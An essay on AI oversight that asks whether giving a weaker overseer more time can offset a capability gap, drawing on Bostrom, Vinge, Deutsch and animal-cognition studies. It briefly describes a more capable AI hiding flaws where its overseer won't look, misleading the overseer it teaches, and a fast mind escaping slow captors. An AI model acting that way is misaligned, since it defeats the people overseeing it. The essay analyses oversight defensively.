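# Can extra time let a weaker intelligence oversee a much stronger one?

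## What does giving an overseer more time mean?

Suppose an AI system runs a drug laboratory. Once an hour, it proposes an action, such as ordering a chemical, starting a reaction, or putting a compound forward for trials in patients. A second AI system, less capable but running 100 times as fast, approves or rejects each proposal before anything happens. Each hour in the laboratory gives the second system 100 hours of its own time, or a little over four days. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, ask whether that extra time can make up for the difference in ability. The question matters because developers are trying to build systems more capable than anyone available to supervise them.

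The fast system is the *overseer*, the person or AI system that judges, approves or rejects what another system does. The system in charge of the laboratory is the *overseen system*, which is always the more capable one here. The *capability gap* is how much better the overseen system does the task when both have equal time. The *speed advantage* is the ratio of the overseer's thinking time per action to the overseen system's, which is 100 to 1 if the overseen system thinks for its whole hour.

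### Why a more capable system is hard to supervise

Oversight stops bad actions before they take effect, and during training it also supplies the judgments from which a system learns what counts as good work. It does both less well when the overseer understands less than the system does. Ansh, in a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that modern machine learning relies heavily on the labeller (whoever marks the training examples) being more capable than the model that learns from the labels. Otherwise the model learns the labeller's mistakes. If the laboratory overseer can't tell a safe compound from one that merely looks safe, it approves both, and training then favours whichever the system finds easier to make.

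Ansh describes two broad remedies. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* leaves the overseer unchanged and aims to get the stronger system to learn the right lesson from flawed labels. *Scalable oversight* strengthens the overseer, for example by giving it extra time. This boost has to grow as the overseen system improves, so its practicality depends heavily on how quickly the required speed advantage grows with the capability gap. If overseeing today's system takes 100 hours of thought per action and next year's takes 200, a developer can probably pay for the difference. If next year's takes a million hours, the overseer would need 114 years of thought for each hourly action, and extra time would no longer be a practical remedy, even if it might work in principle.

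### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways a mind might surpass human minds. Katja Grace (2014) summarised them for a reading group in *Superintelligence 5*. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only faster. Bostrom's example, quoted by Chen (2023) in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, is a human brain simulated on fast hardware. At ten thousand times normal speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

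A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing thinking system. Corporations are the closest existing example, according to AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent*, though Bostrom reserves the term for something much more powerful. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do intellectual work that other animals cannot.

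*Quality of thought* here means what a mind can work out in a given number of thinking steps, regardless of how fast it takes them. The overseen system in the laboratory has a higher quality of thought than the overseer, but the overseer is faster and could work with others. The question about time is therefore whether greater speed and numbers can substitute for quality of thought.

Bostrom's answer was a qualified yes. In Grace's summary, the three forms differ in their "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is especially good at. They share the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually bring about the others. A fast enough mind, for example, could spend centuries of thinking time designing a smarter one. Indirect reach is of limited help to an overseer, who has to judge a particular action at a particular time and so depends on direct reach. If the laboratory overseer uses its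 100 hours to build a smarter successor, the successor does the judging, and somebody has to oversee the successor.

One participant in the discussion under Grace's summary doubted that quality is separate from speed. A person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, very slowly, and so can solve any problem that a computer can. The participant suggested that a smarter mind might therefore just be a much faster one. Another participant answered that carrying out the right procedure is different from working out which procedure to carry out. That seems right, so the case for time has to assume that the overseer has *general intelligence*, which here means the ability to form whatever concepts a problem needs, given time and memory. Such an overseer would eventually find the right procedure, but one without general intelligence might never find it, however long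 it had.

How much later depends on the problem. One example in the same discussion is an improved search method that cuts the work from about n² steps to about n log n, where n is the number of items. Suppose the laboratory wants to find duplicates in a list of chemicals. The overseer compares every entry with every other, which takes about n² steps, while the overseen system sorts the list first, which takes about n log₂ n. Ignoring constant factors, a speed advantage of 100 lets the overseer keep up on lists of up to about 1,000 entries. At a million entries, its method needs 50,000 times as many steps, so even with that advantage it is 500 times too slow. The gap keeps growing with the list, so no fixed speed advantage is enough for every size, but the overseer would close the gap if it thought of sorting. More work can make up for lower quality more easily in clinical trials, where a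 cruder trial design can match a cleverer one by running more trials.

### Ways of supplying the time

The laboratory overseer gets its 100 hours by running fast, but it could also get them by making the laboratory wait. For a trained AI model, longer deliberation means more *test-time compute*, the computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. Four days of thought also produce more than a mind can hold at once (Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks of information), so the overseer needs *external memory*, such as notes, files or other records outside the mind, to build on its earlier work. Paper may not fully replace working memory. A participant in the reading-group discussion observed that it works well if working memory is a place to store ideas, but less obviously so if thinking requires working with several ideas at once.

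Running the overseer faster keeps the laboratory on schedule but doesn't speed up experiments. The overseer can reread a proposal a hundred times in an hour, but a test that takes a day still takes a day. Another participant noted that even a superintelligent drug developer would have to wait years to see what a drug does to patients. When only an experiment can settle the overseer's doubt, 100 hours of fast thought are less useful than 100 hours of delay. Slowing the overseen system, as Lester Leong proposes in *Slowed ASI*, would give the overseer time to run experiments. A human overseer can't run faster, and has to rely on delay, on slowing the overseen system, or on colleagues.

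Colleagues or copies can also provide more thinking time. A hundred overseers at normal speed do 100 hours of thinking in an hour, but they do it side by side. Suppose the overseen system proposes a recipe of 100 reactions, each of which starts from the product of the one before, and lists only the ingredients to add. The overseer wants to know the final product, and needs an hour of thought to work out the product of each reaction. One overseer at 100 times normal speed can go through the reactions in order within an hour. A hundred copies at normal speed would need 100 hours, as a single copy would, because none of them can start on a reaction until the previous product is known. This is a *serial* task. If the system had proposed 100 unrelated recipes of one reaction each, the task would be *parallel*, and the copies would finish in an hour.

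Serial work can become parallel if the overseen system shows its working. Suppose the recipe states the product of every reaction. Each of the hundred copies can then take one reaction and confirm that the stated ingredients give the stated product, so they all finish together. However, the copies are then checking an answer rather than working one out.

Grace lists the drawbacks of using more people instead of a faster one: the task has to be divisible, coordinating the parts takes more effort, and the group can't produce any single thing as quickly. She suggests that a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. She infers that a comparable fast mind can do whatever a group can, at least as well. She considers a possible exception, that groups bring varied knowledge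 and approaches, but sets it aside because a single fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

Copies of one AI model don't bring much variety. If an overseer misses 5% of dangerous recipes through random slips, only one in 8,000 will get past three independent readings. If it misses the same 5% every time because it doesn't know the chemistry, it will still miss them on the hundredth reading. Thinking longer or running faster doesn't fix this, unless the overseer uses the extra time to learn the chemistry.

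The evidence from larger groups of people is not very encouraging either, though it is loose. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes a 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues, in which a group's performance across tasks was more closely related to how well its members coordinated than to their average or highest intelligence. Phil Goetz, commenting under Grace's summary, claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as he guessed the number of scientists had grown. Others replied that the easy discoveries had been made first, and one pointed out that the available facts fit either explanation. Still, it isn't safe to assume that 100 copies of an overseer working for an hour each can do as much as one copy working for 100 hours. *Amplification*, which means building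 a stronger overseer from many copies or short sessions of a weaker one, tries to organise the copies so that their hours do add up.

### Vetoing, checking and finding the answer

What an overseer must do with the extra time depends on its job, and the least demanding job is to veto recognisable disasters. The laboratory overseer refuses to let the system make a known nerve agent or switch off the ventilation, and it needn't understand why the system wanted to. It can also do much of the thinking in advance. Grace gives the example of a shop chain dealing with a thief. The company, acting through the employee on the spot, responds no more slowly than an individual would because it has already worked out its procedures, perhaps over months or years. An overseer could likewise spend weeks deciding what to refuse and then apply the list in minutes.

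An overseer succeeds at vetoing if it blocks every action of the kinds it set out to block and passes enough of the rest for the laboratory to be worth running. The word "recognisable" matters here because the recipe of 100 reactions might end in a nerve agent without naming it, and the overseer would then have to work out what the recipe makes before it could refuse.

*Checking* is deciding whether a proposed answer or action is acceptable, rather than producing one. For example, the overseen system might claim that a compound lowers blood pressure without harming the liver, and give its reasons. The overseer succeeds if it accepts sound claims and rejects unsound ones, with few enough errors for the purpose. Work on scalable oversight often rests on the hope, as Ansh puts it, that verification is generally easier than generation. This is clearly true of some problems. Finding the prime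 factors of a large number might take years, but a single multiplication confirms them. It's much less clear that checking the claim about the liver is easier than producing it.

How much extra time helps also depends on whether the overseen system is trying to get past the check. Ansh would evaluate any oversight method twice, once assuming that the system isn't working against its overseers and once assuming that it is. Extra time should help more in the first case, because honest mistakes aren't deliberately hidden. A more intelligent system working against its overseer can put a flaw where that overseer is least likely to look, and the flaw may survive a very long search. *Debate*, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is meant to give the judge capable help in finding such flaws.

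The most demanding job is discovery, which means finding the answer oneself. The overseer knows the disease but receives no compound, and it succeeds if it finds a drug as good as the overseen system's within its allotted time. An overseer that could do this for every task would have closed the capability gap, and the overseen system would only save it time.

Ansh similarly sorts fields into those where people can do the work, those where they can only evaluate it, and those where they can do neither, but doubts that this is simply an order of difficulty. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as making advanced AI safe, and people may be better at it only because they have worked on it more. This is a guess, as Ansh admits to not knowing cryptography well. If it's correct, it strengthens the case for giving an overseer more time, because some of what the overseer can't evaluate today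 would be beyond them because too little work has been done on it, and extra hours allow more of that work.

An argument about one of these jobs may not apply to the others. The factoring example shows that an overseer can fail at discovery and still check answers well. An overseer might also confirm that all 100 reactions work as stated but miss the danger because it doesn't know what the product does to people. Even an overseer that has discovered a safe drug of its own still doesn't know whether the different compound in front of it is safe. The argument that a limited mind could never invent chemistry, however long it lived, is about discovery, so it doesn't by itself show that such a mind couldn't keep a laboratory from making nerve gas.

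## Would an animal with unlimited time arrive at human science?

The best-known argument that extra time can't make up for a lower quality of thought uses a dog as its example. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who thought that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine their results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked at home by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would almost certainly find a way out over a period of years, as the prisoner experienced them. Five years of planning would take less than three minutes of the captors' time.

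The prisoner is faster than a person but no cleverer, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity" would be profoundly different, and illustrated the difference with a dog whose mind had been sped up enormously. He asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would give the dog a single insight of the kind people have, and evidently expected that it would not. At the prisoner's speed, the thousand years would pass in under nine hours.

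Vinge's dog is a better match for an overseer than his prisoner is, because the overseer is less capable than the system it guards, while the prisoner and captors are equally clever. If a million-fold speed advantage lets a prisoner get past equally clever guards, it ought to help a guard against an equally clever prisoner too. But if Vinge was right about the dog, speed may be of little use to a less capable overseer.

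### From dogs to average people and chimpanzees

Four years later, the dog example came up again on the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human beings. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human brain or a dog's brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He described a scheme in which trained poodles carry out the steps of a computer program. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), a writer on AI, replied that the program, not the dogs, would be intelligent.

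Anders Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, answered that an uploaded dog, meaning one whose brain runs as software, would still be a dog after millennia. In his view, speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given period but doesn't improve its solutions. But speed may also improve solutions, because a mind that can try a thousand and recognise the best will usually end up with a better one than if it had tried ten. Damien Sullivan (1997), another member of the list, described intelligence roughly as doing a number of things, seeing what happens, keeping what worked best and repeating. He added that the hard part is how a mind represents ideas and selects among them. A dog can try many ways to open a gate because it can tell when the gate is open, but it can't try out theories of gravity because it has no way to represent one and wouldn't recognise a good one.

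Hal Finney (1997), replying in the same exchange, was more interested in people. He recalled arguing in a June 1996 debate on the list that an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. This is a much bolder claim than Vinge's, because dogs and people differ in language and much else, while the average person and Albert Einstein belong to the same species and could have had the same education. If Finney was right, even the capability gap between two people can be too large for unlimited time to overcome.

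Sullivan disagreed. He thought that a dog's hardware rules out general relativity, but that a normal person, or one not very far above average, might work it out. He based this on his own schooling. Calculus seemed fairly logical to him in eighth grade because he had learned algebra in fifth, which happened only because his parents fought for it. One man's schooling can't settle the question, but it does show that Finney's claim leaves open how much the average person may learn from others before starting. Einstein also built on other people's work, since mathematicians had already published the geometry he needed.

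Finney suggested a test in which an average person gets unlimited time to solve hard problems from the tests of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, though he worried that cheating might be hard to prevent. If people still couldn't solve some problems after months that others solved in minutes, that would be evidence that time doesn't close even a modest gap in intelligence. Success would be less informative, because a Mensa puzzle needs no new concepts, whereas general relativity needed several and took Einstein years.

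Later discussions of AI often use a chimpanzee as the animal and extend the time to a million or ten million years. The chimpanzee is a stronger example than a dog, which differs from a person in so many ways that its failure is no surprise. Chimpanzees are among our closest living relatives. Their brains are about a third the size of ours, and their lineage separated from ours only about six million years ago. If a difference that small puts science permanently out of reach, a fairly small difference between an overseer and an AI system might put oversight out of reach too, however much time the overseer has.

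### The argument step by step

Applied to human overseers, the argument runs as follows:

1. A chimpanzee would never arrive at human science, however long or fast it thought.
2. The quality of its thought is what stops it.
3. A sufficiently advanced AI system will exceed people in quality of thought as people exceed chimpanzees.
4. So the system will understand things that people would never work out, however long they had.
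5. People can't reliably judge actions that depend on things they could never work out.

If all of this is true, no speed advantage would let people oversee such a system. Critics have disputed almost every part of the argument, starting with what it means to give a chimpanzee ten million years.

### What the animal gets besides time

A single chimpanzee that never aged would still have a finite memory. Vinge thought that even a human mind that lived so long would resemble "a repeating tape loop" within a few millennia unless its capacity grew. In a later discussion of his essay with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he added that people who became software and ran faster would stay within "the compass of the original blueprint", even if they were immortal. So on Vinge's view a solitary human also reaches a limit, and the chimpanzee's failure distinguishes it from us less sharply than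 the example suggests. Defenders of the argument can reply that people write things down, so a person could use at the age of 5,000 what she worked out at 300, which a chimpanzee can't do.

Now suppose a whole population in which the young learn from the old. Chimpanzees are in effect a real case of this. If only 100,000 of them were alive at any time since their lineage separated from ours, they have lived a total of 600 billion chimpanzee-years, 60,000 times the ten million years in the thought experiment, and they have no science. This gives the argument some support, although wild chimpanzees spent the time looking for food rather than thinking about physics, and they lived most of those years in parallel, without building on one another's work.

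The long absence of science among chimpanzees is also weaker evidence than it looks that they would never develop it. In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of the analogy, one participant put the origin of *Homo sapiens* at about 200,000 years ago, farming at 12,000 and modern-style writing at perhaps 5,000. Someone who watched the species for its first 188,000 years, 94% of its history so far, would have seen neither farming nor writing and might have concluded that people were incapable of them. The comparison is imperfect because, as another participant replied, hunter-gatherers already had sophisticated technology, and people have long depended on ways of preparing food that each generation learns from the last.

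A population that can evolve is a different case. Lester Leong, who wants to slow the overseen system down, points out that apes did catch up with humans by evolving into them, though those apes were ancestors we share with chimpanzees. This is a good objection to the claim that no ape lineage could ever reach science, but it isn't much help to an overseer. At a million times normal speed, six million years of evolution would still take six years for each action under review, and a different kind of mind would then judge the action. Defenders of the claim can reply that they meant a mind of fixed quality. That seems a fair reading, but it makes the claim less applicable to AI overseers, because developers can retrain them between actions.

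### Would a person do any better alone?

The thought experiment compares one animal's mind with the output of human civilisation. No single person produced human science, and someone who grew up without language or records might not produce any of it. One participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* claimed that a child without human culture behaves no more intelligently than a chimpanzee. The evidence for this is poor, because there have been few such children and they also suffered severe neglect, so it's hard to separate the effects of lacking culture from those of neglect.

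Another participant made a better case by summarising *The Secret of Our Success*, a book by Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve. Most people can learn mathematics, but few would have invented Arabic numerals. European explorers got into trouble where hunter-gatherers lived, because they lacked local knowledge. Some isolated societies lost the ability to build complex things such as boats when their populations became too small. The same participant doubted that a modern language model could have done much if trained in 1950, with no internet to learn from.

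If Henrich is right, the chimpanzee may fail because it lacks a culture, and a solitary human would fail too. A strong reply is that a chimpanzee in a university library with patient teachers still won't learn physics, whereas a human child there might. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who rejects the analogy between chimpanzees and people facing AI, grants in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that any educated human can learn a good deal about the history of life and the likely future of the universe, and that no chimpanzee can. Whatever enables the child to use the library is part of the child's quality of thought, even if it evolved for learning from other people rather than for physics.

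Defenders also ask whether one human would do more science than a great many chimpanzees working together at enormous speed. It seems obvious that the human would, despite the chimpanzees' advantage in numbers and time. The comparison is unfair as a test of raw ability, since the human has had an education, but it is fairer as a comparison of overseers, who bring whatever education they have to the job. Still, in this example speed and numbers fail for minds without language, whereas people and the AI models that might serve as overseers have language. To apply the example to them, defenders need a further argument that future AI systems will have an advantage over language users as large as the one language users have over chimpanzees.

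### Could the same step happen again?

Vinding doubts that any such advantage is possible. He calls the step from ape to human a "zero-to-one" difference. People have an advanced symbolic language, theories of physics that predict the motions of the planets so accurately that a greater mind could only improve on the details, and technology that builds on that of their ancestors. Apes have none of these. An AI system could have more of all this than we do, but it couldn't repeat the move from having none to having some. Vinding adds that much of the move came late, between early and modern humans, so culture produced it as much as biology did.

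Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who was responding to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson answers that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of understanding anything abstractly. People can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general, so they could understand much about minds more capable than their own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who applies this to a computer built around an entire star. The computer would still obey the laws of physics, and Naam says he could use mathematics to describe the limits on how much it computes.

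This is true, but an overseer can know the limits on a mind without being able to judge what it does within them. In the drug laboratory of the previous section, the overseer might know how many calculations the system performs each second and still not know whether its compound will damage the liver. Vinding was mainly writing about how suddenly AI might advance, and general principles may be enough for that purpose, but an overseer has to approve or reject a particular compound.

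Vinding also argues that there may be less room above the best humans than people imagine. In chess, the Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner starts at around 300, Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882, and Vinding cites estimates of about 3,600 for the best possible machine. On those figures, the distance from beginner to champion is more than three times the distance from champion to the best possible machine. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game. The ratings are also poor reassurance for an overseer, because a player who is 700 points behind can expect to score less than 2%. And because they come from games with equal time, they can't show whether Carlsen could avoid losing to the best possible machine if he had a month for every move, which is what the overseer would want to know.

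Nobody knows whether language and cumulative technology were the last steps of their kind. We have seen only one such step, which is little evidence either way. The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises a similar objection to the whole analogy. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards but don't dominate them the way people dominate chimpanzees, and these cats sometimes kill them. The author infers that some qualitative divide separates people from other animals, and considers it an open question whether another will separate AI systems from people.

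Defenders can also argue that a difference of degree would be enough. A person takes 20 or 30 years to become an expert and can pass on only part of what she knows, while developers can copy a trained AI system, with everything it has learned, in minutes. If passing on knowledge put people so far ahead of apes, systems that do it much better might get equally far ahead of people. This seems to me the most serious reply to Vinding, but it is weaker against AI overseers than against human ones, because developers can copy an AI overseer just as easily.

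### Discovering and checking

An overseer usually has to veto or check rather than discover, and animals manage some of that without science. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Finney considers how insects deal with people. Butterflies don't understand what a person is, but they avoid large animals, and this sometimes saves them from capture. Lice and cockroaches thrive among people with just as little understanding. Finney concludes that we might predict some simple things about minds far beyond ours, at a level of detail we can grasp.

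The insects also show the limits of such predictions. A butterfly flees a net, but it cannot respond to a decision to build on its meadow. An overseer that knows nerve agents only by name would be just as helpless against one that has no name.

A dog, similarly, could never invent a stew, but it can tell stew from sawdust. It will also eat chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, because it can't taste the danger, and sniffing for longer wouldn't help. People are much better at checking what they couldn't have discovered. Finney's average person may never arrive at general relativity, but could learn from a teacher that the theory predicts how far the sun bends starlight, and then compare the prediction with measurements from an eclipse. This counts against the last step of the argument, though defenders can reply that the person needs an honest teacher and a prediction that is simple to test,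 and that an overseen system might supply neither.

### What stops animal knowledge from building up

Researchers can't run an animal experiment for ten million years, but they can look for what holds chimpanzees back. They study cumulative culture, which *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* defines as a process in which individuals modify behaviour they learned from others, and the population keeps the modifications. Researchers sometimes call this "ratcheting", because little slips back. Over time, the process produces techniques more complex than any individual could invent in a lifetime.

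One possible explanation is that chimpanzees reason less well than people, but toddlers seem to have little advantage over apes at working things out alone. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* summarises a 2007 study in which Herrmann and colleagues compared apes and children. Chimpanzees with an average age of ten and children aged two and a half performed very similarly on physical tasks, while the children did better than both chimpanzees and orangutans on social ones. These results suggest that extra time alone wouldn't obviously favour the toddlers.

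However, the battery may be too coarse to detect the differences in reasoning that matter for science. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes. The raven study found that ravens match apes too. If monkeys, ravens and apes all do about equally well, it is less surprising that toddlers do no better than apes on the physical tasks. The toddlers were also only two and a half, and children go on developing long after that age.

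In 2012, Dean and colleagues tested accumulation more directly by giving a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* describes a design in which longer sequences of actions earned better rewards, so a group could start with an easy solution and build on it. Group members could also learn from one another's attempts. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the more advanced solutions spread among the children but not among the chimpanzees or monkeys. The researchers also saw a lot of imitation, teaching and sharing among the children, but not among the other animals. It's hard to tell which of them mattered, since the children did all three. If these habits made the difference, more hours with the box would have done little for the chimpanzees unless they also found a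 better way to pass on what one of them had learned.

Chimpanzees also tend to stay with a method that works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, researchers taught chimpanzees a laborious way to get a food token out of a puzzle box, then let them watch a high-ranking female use a more efficient one. Few switched while the old method still worked. When the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that watched a knowledgeable one switched. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) studied 167 children aged three to five. Most of those who had first learned an inefficient method switched to a better one when they saw it.

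The chimpanzees could evidently have changed their method but had little reason to, and more time would mostly have given them more practice at the old one. An overseer could have the same problem if it spends all of its 100 hours on a checking method that appears to work.

Animals can learn from others what they don't work out with time alone. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) taught some chimpanzees a skill that the animals had failed to invent, and others then acquired it by social learning. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in an animal with a far smaller brain. Bumblebees learned from trained demonstrators how to open a two-step puzzle box, which they didn't work out by themselves.

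An animal may therefore be able to learn something it failed to invent. But in both experiments people trained the demonstrators, so neither shows that chimpanzees or bees would discover the behavior on their own. An overseer might likewise learn chemistry that it would never have worked out itself. But its best-informed teacher may be the system it is supposed to check, and that system, unlike the demonstrator bees, could have a reason to mislead it.

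Demonstrations don't always work either. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, four chimpanzees developed no stone-tool abilities in a six-hour session without instruction. They still didn't learn to make and use the tools after researchers tried six ways of providing social information. Four animals are too few to establish what the species can do, and six hours is too short to show what chimpanzees could learn with unlimited time.

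Some animals get further with more time. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* reviews an experiment in which five chimpanzees, working individually, invented only part of a sequence of actions. Some chimpanzees in a group without a trained demonstrator eventually discovered the whole sequence, though a shorter experiment might have suggested that they couldn't.

What an animal could achieve with unlimited time therefore depends on whether its discoveries accumulate. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument, based on more than 30 years of field studies, that chimpanzee techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey and termites have built up over generations. Boesch infers this from differences in techniques across sites; nobody observed the buildup directly.

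A simple model shows why accumulation matters. Suppose a group invents one technique per generation and forgets 10% of those it already has. Its stock levels off at ten, where it forgets one technique for every one it invents, and even unlimited time won't raise it further. If the group forgets only 1% per generation, the limit rises to 100.

Suppose instead that techniques lead to other techniques, so that every 100 produce five new ones per generation. A group that forgets six in every 100 each generation will gradually lose everything, while one that forgets four will double its stock about every 70 generations. A small difference in how well animals learn from one another could then separate a culture that loses its techniques from one that eventually reaches science. That would explain how chimpanzees can be so similar to us and yet have no science, and it would fit Vinding's view that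 the decisive step happens only once. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* leaves open whether getting past that point takes special cognitive abilities or only social transmission. Similarly, extra time won't help an overseer much if it loses or misreads its earlier findings as fast as it makes new ones.

None of these experiments tests oversight, since no animal had to judge whether another's solution was sound. A closer test would use a box that a chimpanzee can't open and two demonstrators. One demonstrator's actions would release the food, and the other's very similar actions would jam the lid at the last step. Some chimpanzees would watch for an hour and others for a month before choosing which demonstrator works on a new box. If the ones that watched for a month chose no better, that would be evidence that extra time can fail to improve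 checking as well as discovery.

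## Is there a level of general intelligence above which time is enough?

On one view, general intelligence has a threshold. Minds below it can't form certain concepts however long they think, while minds above it can eventually form any concept that any other mind can, and differ only in how long they take. If humans are above the threshold and chimpanzees are below it, unlimited time would be enough for a human overseer, even though no amount of time would let a chimpanzee understand physics.

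Leong's proposal to slow the overseen system needs something like this threshold. *Slowed ASI* treats total intelligence as the product of quality, speed and the number of agents. On that formula, an overseer with a fiftieth of the system's quality would match it by running fifty times as fast. But speed can't help an overseer with no ability at all on some kind of problem, because its quality there is zero and so is the product. In 2026, Leong argued that chimpanzees could never reason about economic policy because they aren't general intelligences, whereas a frontier AI model (one of the most capable in existence) is. He holds that one general intelligence can in principle discover anything another can, perhaps much less efficiently, and that a speed advantage makes up for the inefficiency.

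The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Some minds can form whatever concepts a problem needs, given time and memory, and others can't.
2. An advanced AI system will act on concepts that only minds of the general kind can form.
3. An overseer can judge an action only if it can form the concepts that the action depends on.
4. So only a general intelligence can supervise such a system.
5. Any general intelligence can form every concept that another can, given enough time and memory.
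6. An overseer that can form the concepts behind an action can judge the action.
7. People are general intelligences, and current AI models may be too.
8. So people, and perhaps current AI models, can supervise such a system if they have enough time and memory.

This claims both that *only* a general intelligence can supervise another and that general intelligence is *enough*, given time and memory. Either claim could be true without the other. If a simple device can supervise a brilliant system in some respect, the first claim is false, regardless of what people can do with unlimited time. The second is false if an overseer needs general intelligence but can still fail with it.

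Auditing gives some reason to doubt that time is enough. Auditors and fraudsters are both general intelligences, yet auditors miss frauds, sometimes for years. They could easily have understood these frauds but didn't think to look in the right place. More time would help, but how much they would need depends on how well the fraudster hid the fraud.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, has made the fullest case that any general intelligence can understand every concept. He calls people "universal explainers". *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or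 memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He argues that if we fall short in some way that automation can't remedy, the world isn't explicable, and that believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

But another mind might have special hardware for concepts that we can't form. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that an artificial device could replace such hardware. A part of the brain that produces mathematical insight can affect the rest only through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals would do the same job. Someone born without that part could have the device fitted and gain the insight. Deutsch even thinks that an ape could have a fully human mind if someone could rearrange its brain at the level of neurons, because he thinks apes mainly lack the right program.

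The argument about hardware is fairly convincing, but it assumes the overseer can get new brain parts as well as more time. A person with new brain parts is a different overseer, and someone has to design the parts. If only the overseen system understands the concept well enough to design them, people would have to let that system rebuild the mind that is supposed to judge it.

Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism is weaker. Dogs can't understand electrons, and nobody thinks this makes electrons supernatural. One mind may be able to explain something that another can't, so Deutsch needs a further reason to think that nothing is beyond our understanding in the way electrons are beyond a dog's. His reason is that explaining is a single ability, which a mind either has or lacks.

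Patel asked whether that ability extends to everyone. He said that 21–24% of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they can't find the expiry date on a driver's license, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, apart from people with serious brain defects, but that they would have to learn much more than physics, including the habits of thought of a whole intellectual culture. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel thought it simpler to suppose that some people have less cognitive power, and pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch answered that the twins might share some unmeasured trait that affects how adults treat them.

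That exchange doesn't settle why people differ, but even if Deutsch is right, extra hours alone wouldn't get those people to quantum computing. They would also need teachers, a reason to learn and a culture that had already worked out most of the ideas. Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that for most of our species' history our ancestors were "barely people", though not because their brains were inadequate. If so, minds above the threshold achieved little of what they could have for many thousands of years. An AI overseer might likewise be able to work out a new branch of chemistry but spend its century of thinking time on something else.

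It is harder to say whether current AI models are above the threshold. Leong expects sufficiently advanced AI to succeed at tasks it wasn't trained for, by reasoning its way to new knowledge as people do. Deutsch guesses that every true AI would be a universal explainer, but he also wrote that programs could get much better at imitating people without coming any closer to thinking. He was writing in 2011 about much cruder programs, so the remark is weak evidence about today's models.

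There is also no agreed test for this threshold. *Are Human Brains Universal?*, an online post sympathetic to the idea, acknowledges that it has no rigorous definition of "universal", which roughly means able to eventually learn any real-world subject that another agent can learn. Because of the word "eventually", almost no failure could disprove the claim, since an overseer that fails after a year may have needed two. The post also makes its claim about human civilisation, not individual people, and an overseer may have to decide without the rest of civilisation's help.

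Leong suggests an experiment that would at least test the question in particular cases. Researchers would run a stronger model slowly and a weaker one quickly, and see whether the weaker model could supervise work that it couldn't supervise at equal speed. They could then keep doubling the weaker model's time. If the share of bad actions it caught rose from 60% to 75% to 88%, the extra time would be closing the gap. If the share stayed at 75% through ten more doublings, the weaker model would probably be missing something that time doesn't supply, at least for that pair of models and that task.

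### What the theory of computation supports

Much of the threshold's appeal comes from an analogy with computers. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), Egan, a science-fiction writer, says that his 1988 Amiga could do any calculation that his 2008 iMac could if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspects that minds are similar, and that although aliens with a billion-year head start would have plenty to teach us, we could come to grips with it given enough patience and "a very large notebook". The exception he makes is that the Amiga couldn't respond to outside events in real time. An overseer's job is to respond to outside events, so the comparison applies only if the overseer is fast enough or the overseen system waits.

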